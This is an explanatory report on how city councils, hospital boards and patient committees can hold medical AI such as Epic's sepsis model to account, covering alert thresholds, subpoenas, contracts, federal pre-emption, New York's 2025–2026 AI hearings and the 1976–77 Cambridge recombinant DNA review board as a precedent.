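# Local oversight of medical AI: how councils and community committees can hold a system to account without access to its code

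## Medical AI, local oversight bodies and what counts as the code

Medical AI is software with a learned or statistical model that health services use in diagnosis, treatment, triage, clinical notes or decisions about who receives care. Its vendor is the company that sells or licenses it, and its deployer is the hospital, clinic or public agency that uses it on patients. A local oversight body, such as a city council, a hospital board or a panel of patients, answers to the people the health service treats. Few of its members write software, and vendors commonly withhold the inner workings of their products as proprietary.

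In the United States, these bodies oversee hospitals where AI is now common. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 81% used AI of some kind. Hospitals that named at least one use had, on average, about nine of the sixteen listed on the questionnaire. A board member who asks about "the hospital's AI" is asking about several products, often from different companies.

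### Four kinds of system

Risk scores are part of the electronic health record, the database that holds each patient's test results, drugs and notes. Software turns those entries into a number that ranks patients by their risk of events such as a dangerous infection or a return to hospital. In the 2025 survey, 70% of hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their condition.

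Image-reading AI tools mark suspected findings on X-rays and scans, or move urgent cases up the radiologist's queue. About 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret images. Of those, 73% got none of their image tools from the company that supplies their record system, so questions about scans usually go to a different vendor than questions about risk scores.

Language models produce text. Hospitals most often use them as ambient scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note; 73% of hospitals had one. Language models also generated messages to patients at 42% of hospitals, and 32% ran a chatbot for patients. Errors in the text look like ordinary prose, which makes them easy to miss. *Expanding our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* (Wells, 2026), a research agenda from the AI Now Institute, a group critical of the industry, points to scribes that invented conditions and described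 conversations that never took place.

Patients do not see billing and eligibility software at work. Richwine and colleagues found that 53% of hospitals used AI to simplify or automate billing and 30% used it to draft prior authorisations, the requests for an insurer's approval before treatment. Such software can also determine who gets care. *Written Testimony of Varoon Mathur* (Mathur, 2019) gave New York City councillors the example of an algorithm that screened patients for extra help, using the past cost of their care as a stand-in for medical need. The health system had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much help they needed.

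### One sepsis alert, from the record to the bedside

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, the leading US vendor of electronic health records, sells a model that warns of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from Epic showing that 731 hospitals were using version 2 of the model in August 2025.

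Suppose a patient arrives in the emergency department with a fever. A nurse enters her pulse and temperature, the laboratory posts her blood results, and a doctor orders a drug. The model uses 66 features of the record, which Epic derived from 900 candidate variables, as Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Every 15 minutes it computes a score between 0 and 100. Although the score looks like a percentage, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

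The software then compares the score with a threshold. If the score is high enough, an alert becomes active, but somebody still has to see it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes this step at two county hospitals in Houston that ran the older version 1. There the pop-up interrupted doctors and nurses only when they opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6, the threshold that Epic recommended for that version.

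The clinician then decides whether to examine the patient, order cultures and antibiotics, or dismiss the warning. One hospital estimated in an article by Aquino for the trade magazine *CAP Today* that staff answered "probably" 50 to 60 percent of sepsis alerts within 30 minutes. Many hospitals also let staff mute the alert for some hours. Tuttle and colleagues warn that muting an early false alarm can suppress a later alert that matters.

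### Five things that people call "the code"

A councillor who demands the code behind this alert could mean any of five things, and different people control them. Version 2 is a set of decision trees. Each tree sorts a patient by a series of yes-or-no tests on the record, and the results of all the trees combine into the score. At Mass General Brigham, the Massachusetts hospital group that Dutta and colleagues studied, staff retrained the model on local patients.

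| Part | What it is | In the sepsis alert | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | The human-readable instructions of a program; in a learned system they say how the model is trained and run | The procedure that builds the trees and computes a score | The vendor |
| Model weights | The numbers fixed by training that determine the output for a given input | The cut-off points in the trees and the value that each branch contributes | The vendor for the standard version; local training brings the hospital in |
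| Training data | The past cases from which training derives the weights | Records from three other health systems, then about 250,000 local encounters | The vendor and the hospitals that hold the records |
| Input settings | The links between the model's inputs and the fields of the local record | Which local field supplies a laboratory value, and what an empty field means | The deployer, working from the vendor's list of inputs |
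| Alert threshold | The score at which the software raises an alert | A number between 0 and 100 | The deployer, often starting from the vendor's advice |

Source code, which is what most people mean by "code", shows little of what a system has learned. Someone who read only Epic's instructions for building trees would not know which patients set off an alert in Boston. That information is in the weights, which depend on the training data.

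They also depend on the label, the answer that the model learns to predict. Version 2 was trained on cases that met one research definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3. When Dutta and colleagues applied that definition to 198,494 hospital encounters, 2.9% counted as sepsis; under a definition based on the one used in US hospital quality reporting, 1.2% did. A vendor's claim to detect sepsis therefore means little unless the definition is known. The fault in the algorithm that Mathur described lay entirely in the choice of label. Because the program predicted spending, it could have run exactly as its makers intended and still have passed over sick people.

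Input settings can change a model's score. At Mass General Brigham, the vendor fixed the model's form, its list of inputs and its training settings, while the hospital group's own team matched each input to a field in its records. Where the record showed nothing about oxygen, the team set the model to treat the patient as breathing room air. That assumption may well be sensible, but a reader of the vendor's source code would not learn that the hospital had made it.

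The division is similar for language models, except that a hospital can also write standing instructions, or prompts, that shape the model's output without changing its weights. These prompts are the hospital's own text, even when a vendor owns the rest of the system. About half of the AI-using hospitals in the survey by Richwine and colleagues said they had developed some of their tools themselves, and the researchers suspect that this mostly means changes to commercial products, such as prompt writing.

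The threshold is the easiest part for a lay committee to understand, and it directly affects patients and staff. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the system flags, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 30 have sepsis. If the system flags 100 patients and 18 of them have sepsis, its sensitivity is 60% and its positive predictive value is 18%. If the threshold is lowered so that the system flags 200 patients, it might catch 24 of the 30. Sensitivity would then rise to 80%, positive predictive value would fall to 12%, and staff would have 176 false alarms to deal with instead of 82. Which threshold is better depends on how many nurses are on duty and how much harm a missed case does, rather than on programming skill.

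No single alert threshold suits every hospital. Epic suggested 25 as a starting point for evaluating version 2, and Tuttle and colleagues note that each health system makes the final choice. Wong and colleagues worked out the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each of four US health systems, all of which had first tuned it on their own records. The score was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have missed more of its sepsis patients if it had used Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more alerts if it had used Michigan's.

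National device regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the UK Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, decide whether a company may market a medical device for a stated purpose. They do not choose a hospital's threshold, map its records or judge whether its ward staff can handle the alerts, and much billing software falls outside their remit.

### Who sits on the local bodies

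Voters elect city and county councils, usually by district, and councillors divide their work among committees. Mathur wrote his testimony for a joint hearing on electronic health records held by the New York council's committees on hospitals and on technology. In *AI Localism in Practice*, Marcucci, Kalkar and Verhulst call this kind of action by cities and communities "AI localism". They argue that local governments often move faster than national ones because they are closer to the problem, but add that local action is not always good governance.

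Public hospital boards govern the deployer directly. Voters elect the directors of some US hospital districts, and elected officials appoint them in others. Harris County's commissioners, for example, appoint the trustees of Harris Health, which runs the two Houston hospitals with the pop-up alert.

In England, councils responsible for social care normally appoint health scrutiny committees from councillors outside the cabinet, roughly in proportion to each party's strength. Voters therefore choose the members indirectly, and the committee belongs to the council rather than to the National Health Service bodies it questions.

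There is no standard way to select members of community advisory boards and patient panels. A hospital typically recruits them from applicants, local organisations or former patients, so the deployer helps choose its own critics. Advisory board members usually speak for a neighbourhood or group, while patient panel members bring their experience of care.

Community health centres that the US government funds to serve poorer areas have much stricter rules. *Chapter 20* of the compliance manual from the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) requires a governing board of 9 to 25 members. At least 51% must be patients, meaning people who have used the centre within the past 24 months, and as a group they must reflect the centre's patients in race, ethnicity and sex. No outside organisation may pick the chair or a majority of the members. Employees and their close relatives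 cannot serve, and no more than half of the non-patient members may draw over 10% of their income from health care. The boards do more than advise, because HRSA's *Board Authority* gives them general responsibility for approving the policies that staff carry out.

These rules protect a board's independence but limit its technical knowledge. On a nine-member board with five patients, at most two of the other four can earn a substantial part of their living in health care. HRSA wants the non-patient members to bring skills in areas such as local government, finance, law and social services. A centre can also appoint a statistician, who might be one of its patients, but it is not required to look for one.

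### Two separate gaps

A local body can fail to understand a system because its members lack the expertise, or because they lack the right to see it. Complaints about "black boxes" tend not to separate these causes. *How the machine thinks*, an article on systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and a form that arises from machine learning itself.

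An oversight body can have different levels of access to a system. Black-box access lets the body feed the system inputs and see its outputs, but nothing else. White-box access lets it inspect and run the system's weights and code. Vendors who refuse white-box access commonly cite trade secrets, meaning information whose commercial value depends on secrecy and which the law protects against disclosure.

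If a vendor gave a health centre's board white-box access to its model, the members would receive a file of cut-off points and branch values. Most of them could not tell from reading it whether the model was sound or dangerous, so they would need someone to run it on patient records and explain the results. If the board instead recruited a machine learning expert but the vendor showed her nothing, she would know which questions matter but could not check any of the answers. Training courses for committee members would not solve her problem, and a disclosure order would do little for members who cannot interpret what the vendor discloses.

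Access to information about a system can also differ within the health service itself. According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic makes the full details of the sepsis model's development available to its customers, which include hospitals but not city councils or scrutiny committees. A hospital's data staff may therefore have both the knowledge and the documents, while the people with the public mandate have neither.

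Even if a committee closed both gaps, the system would remain partly opaque. Its 66 inputs interact across many decision trees, so a specialist with every file may struggle to explain one patient's score briefly and accurately.

Most practical remedies address either a committee's lack of access or its lack of expertise, and leave part of the other gap. Model documentation is the vendor's written account of what a system predicts, the data behind it, how the vendor tested it and where hospitals should not use it. Outsiders can learn something about the system from it without seeing the code, but they must know enough to notice a missing test. An audit is an examination against stated criteria by someone other than the maker. It gives a committee expert judgement, but the auditor can examine only what someone agrees to make available. Local validation means measuring a system's performance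 on the deployer's own patients. It does not require source code or weights, but the hospital must supply the scores, the patient records and someone who can analyse them. Its findings also become outdated because of drift, the change in a system's performance over time as patients, clinical practice or the software change.

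## What councils and committees can legally compel

A committee can demand information only from someone it has legal power over, and most local powers apply to the hospital rather than the company that wrote its software. A US city council typically has some of the seven powers below, depending on the city's charter and state law. Advisory boards and patient panels can usually only make public-records requests, as any resident can.

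| Power | Whom it binds | What it yields | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Nobody, unless some other law requires attendance | Public answers; testimony from staff, patients and critics | The company stays away, or its witness does not know the answers |
| Subpoena (a legal order to testify or produce documents) | The person or organisation that it names | Sworn testimony and papers | Only a court can enforce it, and the court may refuse |
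| Budget | Bodies that depend on the council's money | Reports and promises in return for funding | It is too blunt for one product |
| Contract approval | The public buyer and, through the contract, the vendor | The papers before signature, and a chance to change the terms | The contract is too small to need a vote, or the hospital signs for itself |
| Appointment | The hospital's governing board | Directors who can ask management for records | Terms are long, and a few seats are not a majority |
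| Public-records request | Public bodies | Documents that already exist | Delay, deletions, and no reach into private hospitals |
| Local law (ordinance) | Whoever the law names within the city | Lasting duties to report, test or stop | State or federal law overrides it, or nobody enforces it |

### Hearings and subpoenas

A council can hold a hearing at little cost and without a judge, but a company can decline an invitation to attend. In July 2026 San Francisco's elected council, the Board of Supervisors, held a special hearing on Kaiser Permanente, a large private health system. Kaiser had spent a year negotiating a labour contract with its mental health clinicians in Northern California. According to KALW's *AI use in mental health care centered in Kaiser contract fight*, employees said that Kaiser's latest proposal would expand the use of AI in their work, and some alleged that Kaiser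 was already using it illegally at intake, the first assessment of a new patient.

The supervisors had asked Kaiser to send a representative, but nobody came. Kaiser told the radio station KALW that it disagreed with the statements of the clinicians, with whom it was in a labour dispute. The supervisors still did not know which software Kaiser used at intake, what it decided, or whether a clinician checked the result. State authorities had more power. KALW notes that years of scrutiny of Kaiser's mental health services, including state enforcement, had led to more than $231 million in penalties and settlements.

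New York's city charter lets council committees subpoena documents and sworn testimony. If the recipient refuses, the Council has to ask a judge of the state Supreme Court, New York's main trial court, to enforce the subpoena. City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) explains that a defeat in court could weaken later subpoenas, and that a subpoena aimed at the mayor's administration also strains relations at City Hall. As of August 2026, Council Speaker Julie Menin had issued no subpoenas in her eight months in office, though she had threatened one after waiting months for contracts from the education department.

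On 5 October 2026, all 51 members of the New York City Council held a hearing on the dangers of AI that lasted nearly ten hours. It dealt with general-purpose AI rather than hospital software, but it tested how much a city can get from a technology company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath. Key4biz's *AI, New York convoca i big sotto giuramento* reports that they confirmed their attendance only after Menin threatened to subpoena them.

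The companies' answers lacked detail. When Menin asked whether they would accept legal liability if a model caused deaths, injuries or serious economic damage, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that the company took its responsibility for safety very seriously, according to Infobae's *Nueva York impulsa controles para la inteligencia artificial tras una audiencia* (2026). When Menin asked how companies measured the risk of their models, Shane Cahill of Meta gave no figure and said he did not have the company's evaluation framework to hand. Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said much more, but they were there as critics of the industry and were not responsible for its records.

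The New York City Council subpoenaed SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 28 September, but the company did not appear. The Council then said it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, and the company agreed to appear on 16 October. In its *Press Releases*, the Council calls this its first subpoena on record against a private actor. No judge ruled on the subpoena, so it remains unclear how far the Council's power over a private company extends.

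A witness under oath must tell the truth, but a company can still send someone who knows little. SpaceXAI sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of government affairs, to testify. Another witness, Devin Kim, said that the company had fired him after he raised safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok, and that only three of its 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there. Castillo Madrid testified that she did not know about his firing or his allegations, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

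The most concrete evidence that day was Menin's demonstration that Grok would produce a sexualised image of her within seconds. She did not need access to its code, because anyone can type a request into a public chatbot. A hospital's sepsis alert has no public interface, so a councillor could not repeat the exercise without the hospital's help.

A committee examining medical AI would often learn more by subpoenaing documents than by subpoenaing a spokesperson. It can demand the contract, local test results and monthly alert counts, and require testimony from someone who has worked with the system. It should request totals rather than patient records, since a dispute over medical privacy could delay everything else.

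### Health scrutiny committees in England

An English health scrutiny committee is in a better legal position than the San Francisco supervisors were. Regulations from 2013 require National Health Service (NHS) bodies, and other organisations that provide NHS care, to give a committee the information it reasonably needs for its work. These organisations must also send staff to answer questions if the committee gives reasonable notice. The duties apply to a private company that treats NHS patients but not to one that only sells software to a hospital, so the committee has to question the hospital instead.

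A hospital's duty to hand over information does not cover confidential material that identifies a patient, or anything that another law forbids the hospital to disclose. A committee can ask for the same material in anonymous form. It can make recommendations and require a written reply within 28 days, but it cannot fine the hospital, cut its budget or order it to switch a system off.

These committees had a stronger power until 31 January 2024, when the government removed it. If they objected to a substantial change in local services, or to how the NHS had consulted them about it, they could formally refer it to the health secretary. Anyone, including a committee, may now ask the health secretary to "call in" a proposed change and decide it, but the health secretary can decline. The NHS must still consult the committee on substantial changes.

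Few AI purchases would count as a substantial change to a service. The regulations do not define "substantial", and a hospital that buys an AI scribe to draft notes would probably say that its service to patients has not changed. A plan to replace a staffed telephone triage line with software would be much more likely to qualify. A committee that wants to use its right to be consulted should therefore ask how the software will change access to care, rather than whether the software is new.

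### Budgets, contracts and appointments: Palantir in New York's hospitals

NYC Health + Hospitals is the largest city-run health system in the United States, with more than 70 sites and over a million patients a year. The state legislature created it as a public benefit corporation, so it is legally separate from the city. In February 2026 The Intercept published details of the health system's contract with Palantir, a data analysis company known for its work with the US military and immigration authorities. The Intercept got the documents from the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation that campaigns against Palantir.

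The hospital system had paid Palantir nearly $4 million since 2023 to help it collect money from insurers and public programmes. The software scanned patients' notes for services that the hospitals had provided but not billed. The contract also allowed Palantir, with the hospital system's permission, to remove identifying details from health information and use the remaining data for purposes other than research. Campaigners cited studies showing that it is often easy to re-identify the patients in such records. The hospital system replied that it used the software only for billing and needed the revenue. Palantir said it did not use or share hospital data beyond the terms of the contract.

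Immigrant groups and nurses objected to giving a company that helps the government find and deport people access to hospital records. As The Intercept reported it, the dispute did not involve whether the software read the notes correctly or added charges that nobody should have paid, so people could object to the contract without understanding the program.

The Council's formal powers over this contract were weak. It votes on the city's budget, which includes money for the hospitals, but a cut large enough to alarm management would hurt patients long before it affected Palantir. The software was also meant to bring in insurance revenue, which does not go through the Council.

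The Council also had no vote on the purchase, because the corporation buys software on its own authority. State law does give the Council a say when the corporation leases out its property, and on 25 November 2025 members dealt with the lease of a three-storey building at Lincoln Hospital (New York City Council, 2025). Some other cities give councillors a vote on large contracts, but the threshold can be high. San Francisco's supervisors generally vote on city contracts worth $10 million or more, or lasting over ten years, so a $4 million billing contract would not normally need their approval.

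The Council also had a slower route through appointments. Under the state law that created the corporation, the mayor appoints ten of its sixteen directors, and the Council chooses five of those ten. Directors can ask management for a contract or a test report without a subpoena. The Council's five choices are a minority of the board, though, and their legal duty is to the corporation rather than to the councillors who picked them. The Council also votes on some of the mayor's choices for other bodies. In November 2025 it refused to put Mitchell Katz, the hospital system's president, on the city's Board of Health, but he kept his job at the hospitals.

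The Council could still question the hospital system in public. Community groups campaigned for weeks and spoke at council hearings, and in March 2026 Katz told the Council that the hospital system would not renew the contract. El Diario NY's *El sistema de salud de Nueva York no renovará su contrato* gives October 2026 as the expiry date and describes his statement as a "communication" to the Council, but gives no hearing date. The article appeared before the contract expired, so it documents only the commitment not to renew. Councillors would need written confirmation that Palantir's access has ended and an account of what happened to any data it held.

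This was an easier win than it looks because the contract was already due to expire in the autumn, as a hospital spokesman had said in February. Katz did not have to cancel anything or pay a penalty. Campaigners who want to influence a hospital's software would benefit from finding out the contract renewal dates first.

### Public-records requests

New York's Freedom of Information Law covers city departments and the public hospital corporation, but not Kaiser or other private health systems. Other states differ on whether their public records laws cover a private company that runs a public hospital.

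A records request covers only records that exist. If a hospital has never measured how many of its sepsis alerts were correct, it does not have to do so because a resident asks. It can also redact trade secrets, and vendors often want a say in what counts as one. Contracts, invoices and board papers are usually easier to get than technical files, and they can reveal what a program is for without anyone reading its code. In the Palantir papers, the stated aim of the note-scanning was to "increase charges captured from missed opportunities".

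The most common obstacle is delay. Gale Brewer, a New York council member, said in the same Council announcement that people can wait months or even years for city records. She sponsored a bill, which the Council passed that day, to create a single website for making and tracking requests. The site will show which agencies are late, but agencies can still contest requests. If a contract lasts three years and the records take two to arrive, residents won't see the terms until the renewal decision is almost due.

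### Local laws and the GUARD Act

A council can pass an ordinance that requires agencies to disclose their algorithms, instead of relying on requests. New York's Local Law 35, for example, makes city agencies list the algorithms that affect the public. The latest list, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), covers 86 tools at 19 agencies in 2025, up from 55 tools the year before. The health department reported 17, more than any other agency. Each entry gives the tool's purpose, vendor and data, which is enough for a councillor to start asking questions.

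The list relies on agencies to declare their own tools. At a 2024 hearing, Council Member Julie Menin cited an AI tool that the education department had used without reporting it (citymeetings.nyc, *Council Member Julie Menin discusses AI governance and introduces Intro 926*, 2024). The Council responded in part with the GUARD Act, three bills it passed on 25 November 2025. City & State (2025) counted the act as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's own algorithms. A 2017 proposal to publish the algorithms' source code preceded those attempts.

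The main bill sets up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The office must assess the risks of agencies' tools before they go into use, take questions and complaints from the public, carry out "corrective action" and report its findings to the mayor and Council, according to intro.nyc's summary, *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). A second bill requires the office to set minimum standards for how agencies buy and use AI that affects the public. The third requires it to publish a list of the systems it has assessed. An office of this kind could help make up for a lay committee's lack of technical knowledge and access, since its staff would have technical knowledge and some right to see inside the agencies. None of the three summaries mentions a duty on vendors to publish code.

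The main bill passed 48 to 0. Intro.nyc, which tracks council bills, still lists it as awaiting the mayor's action, but under the city's rules a bill becomes law after 30 days if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it. The office's strength will depend on its budget and on who runs it. In the version that Gutiérrez, Hanif and colleagues first introduced as *Int. No. 199*, the mayor appoints the director, who would therefore be checking the mayor's own departments.

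It is unclear whether any of this applies to the public hospitals. The GUARD Act regulates city "agencies", which the city's administrative code defines broadly enough to include a government corporation whose expenses the city pays in part. Health + Hospitals receives city money, but state law created the corporation and gives it its powers, and it does not appear among the 58 agencies in the 2025 list of algorithms. Its separate legal status cannot fully explain its absence, because the list includes the city's housing authority and its School Construction Authority, which state law also created.

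Even if the hospitals count as an agency, Local Law 35 might not cover a billing tool. The law exempts software that relates only to internal management, such as "processing payments," if it does not materially affect the public's rights or interests. A hospital could argue that Palantir's product is exempt, though patients whose notes it scanned would probably disagree. The Council could settle both questions by naming Health + Hospitals and medical billing in the law, or the hospital board could adopt the office's standards as its own policy.

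A law can require audits and still be poorly enforced. New York's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in 2023, requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of software that screens job applicants. According to Hoodline (2026), the department responsible received only two complaints during the period that state auditors reviewed, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the companies they examined. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective". Rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them, so they do not complain. Patients are similarly unlikely to know when a risk score moves them down a list.

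The ten bills that the New York City Council examined on 5 October 2026 would go well beyond the city's own agencies. One would prohibit companies from marketing, selling or deploying certain AI models in New York unless an outside party has validated them and a human operator can shut them down. The validation would cover performance, privacy, safety and unequal effects on different groups. Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* gives the maximum penalty as $25,000 per violation. Another bill would require the disclosure of certain safety incidents and could give city agencies 24 hours to report them. Other proposals would let people sue over foreseeable misuse and would pay residents or whistleblowers a share of any fines.

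None of the ten was law when SpaceXAI testified, and BKReader reported on 20 October that the Council was still considering legislation. One objection is cost. *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026), published by the New York start-up site AlleyWatch, warns that a city-run permit system for every AI tool would burden young companies most. A large vendor can spread the cost of validation over hundreds of hospitals, while a new one might have only two customers.

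### Federal limits on local rules

Medical devices, unlike hiring software, are covered by a federal statute, 21 U.S.C. 360k, that limits what states and cities can require. They cannot impose a requirement concerning a device's safety or effectiveness if it differs from, or adds to, a federal requirement for that device. Federal law displaces such a rule even if the rule is sensible, which is called pre-emption. A state or city can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for an exemption, but the FDA decides whether to grant it.

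How much the statute blocks depends partly on how the device reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a woman's state-law claims over a failed pacemaker go ahead. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker as substantially equivalent to an older product, without examining its safety in depth. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a heart catheter that had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. The Court held that this review imposes device-specific requirements, and that state law could not add to them. Both decisions allow state rules that merely duplicate federal ones.

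Suppose a city bans the sale of any AI scan reader that misses more than 5% of strokes among local patients. If the product has premarket approval, the ordinance would very likely fail under *Riegel*. Most AI devices have gone through the lighter clearance process, and for those *Lohr* favors the city. But the FDA has written special requirements for some types of imaging software, including performance tests for programs that move urgent scans up the queue, and a vendor could argue that the city's 5% rule adds to those requirements.

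Some medical AI is not a device in this legal sense. In 2016 Congress removed billing and other administrative software from the definition, so section 360k would not protect a product like Palantir's from a local law. This leaves cities, a little perversely, with the most freedom to regulate the software that decides who pays and the least to regulate the software that has passed the FDA's strictest test.

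Federal politicians have also tried to limit state and local AI laws in general. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most such laws, including those of cities, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national law to override many of them. For a council, the order's immediate effect is a higher risk of being sued. The order cannot repeal an ordinance by itself, because that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

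States can overrule their cities too. A 2025 California law bars new local rules on how developers of the most advanced AI models manage catastrophic risks, so San Francisco could not copy all of New York's October package.

### The city as a buyer

A public hospital that refuses to buy a product is in a different legal position from a city that forbids its sale. Under FDA regulations, section 360k does not pre-empt the specifications that state and local governments write into contracts when they buy devices. The 5% rule for missed strokes, which is doubtful as an ordinance, is therefore acceptable under that section as a condition of purchase. The hospital can also ask the vendor for things that would be hard to obtain through a local law, such as test results by ethnic group or advance notice of each new version.

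The same distinction appears in other areas of US law. In a 1993 case about the clean-up of Boston Harbor, the Supreme Court allowed a public authority to set labour conditions for its own construction project because the authority was acting as a private owner might. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Court had struck down a state rule against buying from companies that repeatedly broke federal labour law, because Wisconsin was using its purchases to punish conduct unrelated to what it was buying.

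The Palantir dispute raises issues on both sides of that line. A rule that no vendor may reuse patient data concerns the service the hospital is paying for. A citywide ban on companies that work for the immigration authorities would look more like the rule in *Gould*, and the federal government might well challenge it. Letting a single contract expire, as Health + Hospitals said it would, carries much less legal risk than either general rule.

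Trump's order also distinguishes between regulating AI and buying it. It calls for a national law that would override state AI rules but not states' own procurement and use of AI. Congress could ignore that exception, but for now the White House has said it does not want to pre-empt local AI purchasing.

A buyer still needs bargaining power. A rural hospital that depends on one company's record system may have to accept its standard terms, while a hospital system the size of New York's can ask for more. A board should seek access to information, local testing and the right to stop using the software before signing or near renewal, when vendors are most flexible. These terms are much harder to add once the software is running.

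A city can even use its purchasing contracts to hold a private health system to account. San Francisco offers Kaiser health plans to its employees, so in its next agreement it could ask Kaiser to disclose where it uses AI in mental health intake and to name someone who will answer questions about it. In July, Kaiser only turned down an invitation. If it accepted these terms and then failed to send anyone, it would be breaking a contract with a large customer.

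## How committees without technical training reach a judgement

A committee that obtains a vendor's test results still has to judge them, though most of its members cannot check the statistics. Cambridge, Massachusetts, faced a similar problem fifty years ago, when scientists at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted to combine genetic material from different organisms and biologists disagreed about whether it was safe.

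### The Cambridge review board, 1976 to 1977

Biologists call this work recombinant DNA research. Guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sorted the experiments into four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. A P3 laboratory restricted entry and used low air pressure to keep organisms from drifting out. A P4 laboratory also had airlocks and showers, and treated its waste and air. In 1976 Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory, and some of its own biologists objected.

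The city council held two packed hearings, on 23 June and 7 July. According to a 2026 retrospective in Cambridge Day, a local news site, councillors wanted to know whether the risk was zero, and the scientists' answers in probabilities were poorly received. At the second hearing the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, complained in its statement *Current Opinion* (1976) that the supposedly safer experiments already under way at both universities could continue.

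The council also asked for a citizens' board to study the hazards. City manager James Sullivan chose residents "from different walks of life" and explained why he had rejected two other options (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people wanted supporters and opponents of the research to sit alongside neutral residents, but Sullivan thought the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of biologists and geneticists, but the dispute had started among scientists, and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already taken a side.

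The board's members included a former mayor who ran a business, a former councillor, a structural engineer, a member of a neighbourhood committee and a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital. None did biological research. But the board was less of a lay body than its reputation suggests. John Brusch was a physician certified in infectious diseases, Constance Hughes was a public health nurse, and the first chairman, Francis Comunale, was the city's health commissioner.

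Sources disagree about the number of members. Science for the People reported nine, the Harvard student newspaper eight, and Cambridge Day seven. Sullivan's numbered list has nine entries, although the fourth name is missing from the archived copy. Most of this evidence would fit if nine people were appointed and eight were members at the end, since the former mayor, Daniel Hayes, had taken over as chairman by January 1977 and an acting commissioner was doing Comunale's job.

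Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research could harm public health in the city. The board could hire scientific consultants with his approval, ask the universities' biohazard committees for reports, and obtain the laboratories' plans. He also asked the universities to send the health commissioner those committees' minutes and let him attend their meetings. His letter set no penalty for refusing, but with a moratorium in force, the universities had good reason to cooperate.

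For four months the members met twice a week and heard both sides, much as a jury would. In December they agreed unanimously that P3 research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. The most important condition required every P3 experiment to use a weakened strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory, a standard known as EK2.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought this so strict that it would make even P4 experiments safe, according to Dalton's student newspaper report, *DNA, Eventually*. Hayes answered that some P4 experiments might later move down to P3 laboratories, and that the weakened strain added caution "at not much trouble to the researcher". George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, still praised the board for educating itself and for its sober judgement.

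The council extended the moratorium by 30 days while it turned the recommendations into law. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had warned that a Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory, proposed a complete ban and lost. On 7 February 1977, he joined the other eight councillors in voting for the ordinance but filed an affidavit stating that he still opposed it, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

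### The ordinance, clause by clause

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on all recombinant DNA work in the city and added local rules. The table's right-hand column suggests the nearest equivalent for a hospital's AI.

| Clause | What it required | Nearest equivalent for medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures manual | A manual for all levels of containment, which the city's committee reviews, and safety training for all laboratory staff | Written instructions on who responds to an alert and how, with training |
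| Institution's own committee | Members from several disciplines, a technicians' representative, and at least one community member from outside the institution whom the city's Health Policy Board approves | A patient on the hospital's AI committee whom the hospital did not pick alone |
| Extra containment | EK2 strains in all P3 experiments | A second safeguard, such as a clinician's check before the output affects care |
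| Testing | Checks on the purity of the host strain and on the resulting organisms' resistance to antibiotics | Local validation |
| Monitoring of workers | A good-faith attempt to detect escaped organisms in laboratory workers, including in the gut | Regular checks on the system's results in use |
| Illness reports | An investigation of every unusual illness among workers, with a detailed report to the health commissioner | Reports of patient harm and near misses |
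| City Biohazards Committee | At least five members, who review all proposals, visit sites and set up a way for staff to report violations | A standing committee of the council or hospital board |
| Premises | No rodents or insects | None |
| Upper limit | No experiments that need more than P3 and EK2; the city's committee must approve any that the NIH moves to a lower level | A list of uses that the board rules out |
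| Penalties | $200 for each day of violation; the health commissioner may also close the facility | A contractual right to stop using the system |

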